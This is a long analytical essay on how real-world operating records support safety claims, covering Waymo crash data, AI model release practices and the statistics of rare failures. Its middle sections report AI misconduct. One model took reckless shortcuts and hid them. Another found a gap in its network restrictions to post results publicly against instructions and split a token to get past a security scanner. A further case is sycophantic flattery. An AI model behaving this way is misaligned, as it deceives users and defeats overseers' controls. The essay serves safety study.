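The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from federal crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less common than human drivers', close to the company's own figure.

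The results varied between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counts only crashes with injuries and covers a longer period. The choice of benchmark may also explain some of the gap between the two San Francisco figures.

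IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would show the same mix. Without mileage, even a good record can look alarming. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile had fallen.

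### The same driver in every car

Most crashes are easy to detect and do limited harm. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. A car can also reduce the harm by braking. According to thevergetoday, a Waymo that had been travelling at about 17 miles per hour hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had slowed to about six miles per hour before the impact, and the child reported only minor injuries.

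But Waymo's cars share their driving software, so they share its mistakes, as copies of a language model do. Large numbers of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at about the same time. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, because the car had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. A few minutes later, another Waymo hit the same truck. Two years later, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped at junctions around the city and blocked traffic.

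Shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix than they are with human drivers, who can't all be retrained whenever one of them makes a mistake. After the Phoenix crashes, Waymo corrected the software in its whole fleet and filed the change as a recall, the formal process for fixing a safety defect in vehicles already on the road.

A recall depends on somebody reporting the fault honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. All of Cruise's driverless cars could have made the same error, and the company recalled 950 of them to change the software.

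By then California had suspended Cruise's permits. Regulators accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had corrected the software within weeks, but it had lost the trust it needed to keep operating.

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a fault that crash statistics could not reveal. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses, and outsiders supplied much of the evidence. A bystander filmed one case in Atlanta, and the Austin school district recorded many more with cameras on its buses. Nobody was hurt, so none of these events would appear in the table above. They were still clear precursors to injury, because a child might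 have been crossing.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December, but the Austin district reported further violations after the company updated its software. The bus cameras let outsiders check the fix without waiting for an accident.

### New software, new cities and snow

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. A study of how to price insurance for self-driving cars, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo combines the miles from all versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse.

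A new version can soon build up enough miles to show that it is safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as earlier versions. Suppose it runs on the whole fleet for a month, or about 17 million miles. Human drivers would average 3.7 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a month with none is good evidence that the new version is safer than they are. At Waymo's past rate, the average would be only 0.2. A version that crashed at five times the past rate would still have a 38% chance of a month with no such crashes.

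Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. Waymo would expect about 12 injury crashes in that month, and it would probably notice if the number doubled. This works only if minor and serious crashes have similar causes. An update that made the car worse in one rare, deadly situation might not change the injury count.

Waymo tests each version against acceptance criteria to decide whether to release it. It uses this record only afterwards, to check whether that process is working. This is close to Koopman's advice to base each expansion on a safety case.

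Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a car's driving record can count as evidence for a new version or a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its assessor, who had 90% prior confidence, is now 95% confident that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that a new city is no more dangerous for the car, another 19 million miles there without a death will restore 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it will take 170 million miles. This is more than the 69 million driven in the first city because the assessor's strong prior evidence was about that city, and it applies to the new one only as far as the two are alike.

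Experience with common crashes seems to carry over fairly well from one city to another. Jang found that a model combining Waymo's records from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin made much better predictions than one that treated each city separately. In the combined model, a city's own record gets between 12% and 46% of the weight, and the average across cities gets the rest. Four cities were too few for Jang to tell whether it helps to give more weight to the ones that most resemble each other.

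Self-driving cars can quickly build up a safety record in a new city, as Waymo's did in Atlanta. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles and been in about seven injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance, so the evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes is already convincing. The cars had been in no serious-injury crashes, but this is less convincing because human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 and had a 15% chance of none.

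The record includes hardly any driving in snow, because Waymo's cities get no appreciable snowfall. Neither Waymo's crash data nor the human benchmark covers it. The confidence horizon for driving in snow is therefore zero, and more miles in Phoenix won't extend it. Waymo will need other evidence to justify its first winter service.

### Why driving suits this method

Counting how often Waymo's cars crash does not require understanding how their software makes decisions. A developer can therefore use operating experience to support a safety claim about a learned system, even one that keeps changing, as long as the claim covers the whole series of versions and not just the latest.

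It helped that Waymo's claim was modest, since human drivers in its areas have a crash with a serious injury or death about once in 4.7 million miles. At 20 miles per hour, that is once in about 230,000 hours, whereas aviation regulators want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Waymo would have needed centuries, even at its present pace, to demonstrate the aviation figure.

Driving also had an existing benchmark, because police had recorded human crashes for decades, on the same streets and with roughly the same definitions of injury. Without those records, nobody would have known whether three serious crashes in 271 million miles was a good result for Waymo.

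The record also grew quickly because each trip is short and its outcome is usually clear immediately. If a car hits someone, the victim, the police and the car's own sensors can provide evidence. Most crashes involve only one robotaxi, so Waymo could have 183 injury crashes, investigate them and keep operating. IIHS still considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion, and has called for better data before these cars become much more common.

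## Releasing, watching and correcting frontier models

Developers of frontier models have to look for failures, because users can be satisfied with a chatbot's bad advice, whereas people in a car crash usually know something has gone wrong. They give a new model to a few people first, keep logs of what it does, read users' complaints and run automated monitors. When they find a fault, they look for its cause and then add a filter, change the model's standing instructions, retrain it or withdraw it.

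Anthropic took most of these steps with its Mythos models in 2026. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers on its own, so in April Anthropic offered it only to organisations that defend important software. The group grew from about 50 to roughly 200 by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the filters pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model.

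Anthropic deliberately made the filters too strict at first, though they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so that staff could find attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that the filters had wrongly caught. In September Anthropic relaxed the filters in Fable 5.1 to allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. Morone and Woodhouse recommended the same approach for dangerous technologies, starting with strict precautions and loosening them as evidence comes in.

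### Four releases of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. It worried that people would use the model maliciously, so it published smaller versions first. A forum post, *Staged release*, quotes the timetable: 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In August OpenAI said it might still change its plan to release the largest version because of misuse of the third version or a partner's findings.

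Before that last step, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That absence of evidence was weak support, because people could run GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them. The Cornell comparison was more useful because it measured what the next step would add, so OpenAI did not have to assume that a larger model would behave like a smaller one.

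### The case for learning through release

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argues that AI is improving step by step, so developers can learn from the present system how to make the next one safe. It says that releasing each system shows how people use and misuse it, and gives society time to adapt. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. If a model is too risky for wide release, OpenAI may limit access to trusted users, or release only tools the model has developed.

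The statement links OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to a time when the company expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led the company's policy research, disputes this. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said the staged release was already iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. He also feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

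Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a more precise version of the argument's assumption, that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can prepare for the abilities that the next model is likely to have, and users help by discovering abilities that the developer missed. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and too small to take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

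The evidence for smooth growth is decent but imprecise. Owen (2024), whom the paper cites, could predict scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also warns that outsiders may discover a technique that makes a released model much more capable, long after its safety tests.

Models that improve smoothly with research effort could still improve very fast over time. If AI takes over much of AI research, models could change enormously within months. DeepMind answers that AI would then have to do much of the safety work too. That might speed up testing and diagnosis, but users would still need time to run into the faults. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance group at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that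 the changes between OpenAI's future systems would always be that small.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, covers the episode from release to correction.

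During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had no release test for it, and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery and more users could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

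OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The cycle lasted about five days, very fast by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the faulty version may have reached hundreds of millions of people.

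Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. OpenAI could have tested for flattery before April, so in that respect the public did testing that OpenAI had left undone. But OpenAI also learned from the release how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could hardly have found out in a laboratory.

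### When a repair spreads

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o by restoring a version that people had already been using, so that version's operating record still applied. Other repairs produce a system that nobody has used before. Adding a filter or a new instruction leaves the fault in the trained model. Retraining can remove the fault, but it can also unintentionally change other behaviour. IBM's engineers also introduced faults while repairing others, but they could at least read the code they were changing.

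OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. In November 2025 the company noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of the word. While training this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures.

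OpenAI had applied those scores only to the Nerdy personality, yet goblins also became more common in answers without it, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own answers had also gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the score and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it. A more dangerous habit could also pass to the next model while engineers were still diagnosing it in the previous one.

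Laboratory experiments have produced much worse side effects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes models that were trained to write insecure code users hadn't asked for and began giving malicious advice and acting deceptively in unrelated conversations. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

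Those researchers' results show that a developer can't check a repair by testing only the behaviour it was meant to fix. Because the researchers used bad examples on purpose, their results don't show that well-meant repairs usually cause harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training, and compares the changes with those in a model trained on harmless data. Developers could use the same design to look for side effects of a repair.

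### Use inside the developer

Staff use a new model before the public does, so some of the risk arises before there is any public experience with it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says that widespread internal use began on 24 February 2026. The public got access to a model of that class 15 weeks later, but never to Mythos Preview itself.

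Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it held a 24-hour review before using the model internally. Staff ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and approved the model. During internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in which the model took reckless shortcuts and sometimes tried to hide what it had done. The review had missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, and believes the final version is greatly improved but not completely free of the problem.

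Testers missed the worst behaviour partly because it was rare. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest acts in fewer than one in 500,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need at least 1.5 million representative outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one clearly dishonest act. Anthropic also found it hard to imitate the very long sessions in which the problems appeared.

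OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that could work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff asked the model to improve a method for training small language models and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The task came from a public contest whose entrants were asked to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its network access, then posted its results there. In another case, it split a password-like token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

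OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

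OpenAI handled this repair well, but the replay covered only a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. A few weeks of limited use can reveal new faults only if they are fairly common. OpenAI also could not take back what the model had posted. It closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

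Anthropic considers a much more serious internal risk, that a model with access to its developer's systems could tamper with them, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Developers who relied on experience from public release would learn of this danger too late, and they might even decide to release the model based on the altered results.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Pausing or withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls every copy. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a week after their launch, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* notes. Anthropic could comply because the models ran on computers it controlled, and it later restored access.

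The Chinese company Moonshot gave up that option with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Moonshot cannot see how people use those copies, add filters to them or withdraw them. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one.

Moonshot therefore had to make its main safety correction before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable at hacking. Users may also be able to restore some of the lost skill with further training. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI advises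 developers to consider such modifications before publishing weights.

If a developer publishes a model's weights and experience then reveals a serious danger, the developer can apply the lesson only to later models. Developers should therefore have stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before releasing a model they can switch off.

### Objections and replies

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, since companies test them among road users who never agreed to take part. But his point about consent applies to the GPT-4o update, which users had no chance to refuse because OpenAI, expecting the change to be subtle, did not announce it in advance.

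Commercial pressure is another worry. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on the long-term risks of AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the GPT-4o decision, OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the product than to its own testers' doubts, which fits Leike's complaint but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also judged that evidence on its own, whereas airlines needed the FAA's permission to fly twin-engine aircraft further from an airport.

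Critics also object that each release speeds up the next. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and warns that the resulting models could lack Claude's safeguards. Competitors also began building at once on the method that OpenAI's model leaked, a small example of the same effect.

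Defenders of release reply that withholding models is risky too. If a developer keeps training in private, the public will eventually get a much more capable system without having had time to adapt to the ones in between. This is a good argument against long secrecy, but it isn't a reply to critics who want developers to slow down training as well as release.

Laboratory tests keep missing faults that real use reveals, and this is the defenders' best evidence. But in two of these three cases, the developer's own staff found the faults before any public release. Developers can therefore learn a lot about how a model behaves on long tasks without exposing the public to it. They need outside users mainly to find out what people will do with a model, and they could start with volunteers.

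### Operating data in a safety case

Recent proposals for AI safety cases combine operating experience with other evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists data from real use as one of seven kinds of evidence. The others are test results, studies of a model's internal workings, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, formal proofs and evidence from models of the system. Developers would update the safety case as monitoring data came in, and a regulator or an independent assessor would check it.

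Lee and colleagues point out that a company often builds its product on another developer's model, which that developer may change without notice. The company's operating record would then describe a model its customers no longer use. A safety case should therefore state which version of the model produced each piece of data.

It should also state which claim the data supports. The user trial of the GPT-4o update produced real operating data, which supported the claim that people liked the new version but provided almost no evidence that it was safe for someone asking whether to stop taking their medication.

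## How much independent experience a deployed AI model supplies

People send AI models billions of requests a day, so a developer can soon report that a model has handled a billion requests without a serious failure. If those requests were independent, the 3/n rule would put the probability of a serious failure below about three in a billion per request, with 95% confidence. But the requests are not independent, and how much evidence they provide depends on the claim they are used to support.

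The right unit of experience to count depends on the failure the developer is worried about. To learn how often its model makes mistakes on ordinary requests, such as adding up a bill, it should count requests. If it is worried that some rare input triggers a flaw in every copy of the model, it should count distinct kinds of input, because a million people asking the same question add little evidence. If it fears that its training method produces a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to deceive the people supervising the model, it should count separately trained models, because a billion conversations with one model amount to a single trial of the method.

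### Requests that succeed or fail together

Requests come in clusters. A shop that builds a model into its customer service sends the same instructions with every customer's message, and if those instructions confuse the model, thousands of answers may go wrong together. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people in one village. They calculate how many independent interviews the survey is worth:

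effective sample = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of requests, m is the number in each cluster, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests in the same cluster. The correlation is 0 if outcomes within a cluster are independent and 1 if all the requests in a cluster succeed or fail together.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If m outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/m. If every pair has correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, so the average is only as precise as one from a smaller sample of independent outcomes.

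A billion requests in clusters of 100,000 make 10,000 clusters. If r is 0.01, the divisor is about 1,001, and the billion requests supply about as much evidence as a million independent ones. The table shows the result for other correlations.

| Correlation within clusters | Effective sample | Highest failure probability consistent with a clean record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 in 333 million |
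| 0.0001 | 91 million | 1 in 30 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

More traffic from the same sources adds almost no independent experience. If every cluster in the example doubled in size, the developer would have two billion requests, still equivalent to about a million independent ones. If the number of clusters doubled instead, the two billion requests would be equivalent to about two million.

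The formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures, so applying it to a clean record is an approximation. The approximation works well in a simple case, where a few clusters contain a flaw that makes the model fail on 1% of their requests and the model never fails elsewhere. The correlation is then about 0.01. A flawed cluster would produce about 1,000 failures, so a clean record means that none of the 10,000 clusters has the flaw. By the 3/n rule, at most about three clusters in 10,000 would have it in future use, which gives an overall failure rate of at most three in a million, the same as the formula gives.

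But if the flaw made the model fail on every request in a cluster, the same clean record would be consistent with a failure rate of three in 10,000. A developer can't tell from a clean record which kind of flaw might remain, because it can estimate r only from failures. It has to use an estimate from earlier failures and assume that the next flaw will resemble them.

### Slips on easy questions

The correlation is usually below 1, partly because models generate text with some randomness. A model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong when asked again.

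Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86%. All five could solve every family at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but used it unreliably.

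A 3% slip rate is enough to produce a gap of about that size, because a model that slips at random that often will get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the next, even for the same question, so repeated requests do help a developer measure slips.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. This makes the test harder than ordinary traffic, so these percentages don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a developer whose users mostly send text could build up an excellent record that was a poor guide to how its model handles photographs.

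Refusals of harmful requests are unreliable in the same way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it chose words with the usual randomness and was given each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most cautious of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

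Wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another AI rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of the 25 versions raised the chance that a model called Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Most rewordings matter less, but a developer who counts kinds of input by their meaning could still mark a kind as safe after testing only a harmless wording of it.

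### Inputs that have not arrived yet

The 3/n rule also shows which inputs a record is likely to include. A billion independent requests have at least a 95% chance of including any given kind of input that makes up at least three in a billion of the traffic. The record may not include a slightly rarer kind, but a service with a billion requests a day could still receive it two or three times a day.

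Tests before release cover far fewer prompts than deployment does. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to fail on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion user requests would contain about a hundred.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They look at how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, even if the model behaves well every time they try it. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

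ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have about a 1-in-460 chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore use a test in which the model never failed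 to predict that failures would become more likely with more prompts.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 prompts and tested them on as many as 90,000 others. Their forecast of the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

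This is useful accuracy for rare events, but the test conditions were favourable. The same AI wrote all the prompts about a given substance from the same instruction, so the small sample was representative of the rest. The method assumes that test prompts will also be representative of requests after release, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues also tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a millionfold increase.

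For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because finding every kind would have taken too many samples. Angell and colleagues later developed a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second AI to judge which answers are harmful.

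They also used these estimates to forecast the risk from prompts they had held back, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so nearly every request would have had wordings in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

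Schwarzer and Niekum got a worse result with prompts written by real users. They took conversations marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the sample, the forecast reflects only the common kinds. When a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare behaviour from the common prompts.

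Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60, and on the toxic prompts a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may fail in ways the score doesn't count.

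Jones and colleagues suggest using their method on live traffic too. A developer could track the riskiest requests so far and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would work like the confidence horizon for self-driving vehicles, except that the developer could see the risk rising before anything failed. It would also reduce the sampling problem, because the sample would come from real users.

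### Similar models from different companies

Evidence about a training method builds up much more slowly. If a company has trained 20 models and none has shown a dangerous disposition, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives the next one a 21/22 chance of being free of it too. That assumes the models are independent trials, but developers reuse data, methods and sometimes the previous model's answers. The "goblin" habit in OpenAI's models reached GPT-5.5 through such reuse. Versions made by adjusting one base model are even less independent.

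Counting other companies' models adds less independent experience than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

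Some of this agreement is harmless, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and people would choose it too. That hardly explains why a Google model and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, the number of independent trials could grow more slowly than the number of models.

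The effective-sample formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation reduces the evidence. If the 20 models form a single cluster with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 20/10.5, or about two independent models. Two successes would leave the next model with a one-in-four chance of failure. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because Kim and colleagues studied mistakes on exam questions and job applications, and models could share those without sharing a disposition to deceive. Even 20 fully independent successes would leave a one-in-22 chance of failure, which is far too high if the failure could be a catastrophe.

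The record may also include failures. Mythos Preview took reckless shortcuts, and whether these show a dangerous disposition depends on how the developer defines one. The developer should fix that definition before it starts counting.

Correlated errors also weaken checks in which one model grades another. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own model therefore doesn't get a fully independent check.

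### How a record goes out of date

Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in about three months. Restarting the count of operating experience with each version matters little for common errors, because a popular model soon receives enough requests to measure them. It matters much more for rare inputs. At a billion requests a day, an input that makes up one in 100 billion requests arrives once every 100 days on average, so a version that lasts 90 days has a 41% chance of never receiving it. The developer can combine the records of several versions only if it has reason to think that they would handle the input in the same way.

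New tools can make a model's operating record irrelevant even if the model stays the same. A model that can only write text can't delete a customer's files, so a billion conversations provide no exposure to that failure. New standing instructions are a subtler change, but developers can sample instructions as they sample prompts. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often it chose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by only 0.05 on average, though they caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

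Attackers change the mix of inputs on purpose. If one request in a hundred million triggers a flaw, a service that handles a billion requests a day will have about ten failures a day. If somebody publishes the prompt and its share rises to one request in 100,000, the same model will have about 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated a milder change. They made forecasts from the gentlest attempts to extract a password and checked them against more aggressive attempts, and the squared error more than quadrupled. They could correct this by training on samples of the aggressive attempts, but a developer has no samples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

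People are also giving models longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time skilled people need for the task. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Last year's operating record might then consist mostly of one-hour tasks when users had started to give models ten-hour ones.

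METR's estimates of the doubling time seem solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% change, growth in the example would still be between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. A tenfold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. Models can now do tasks well over 30 minutes long, so the next tenfold increase probably involves a large change in what they have to do.

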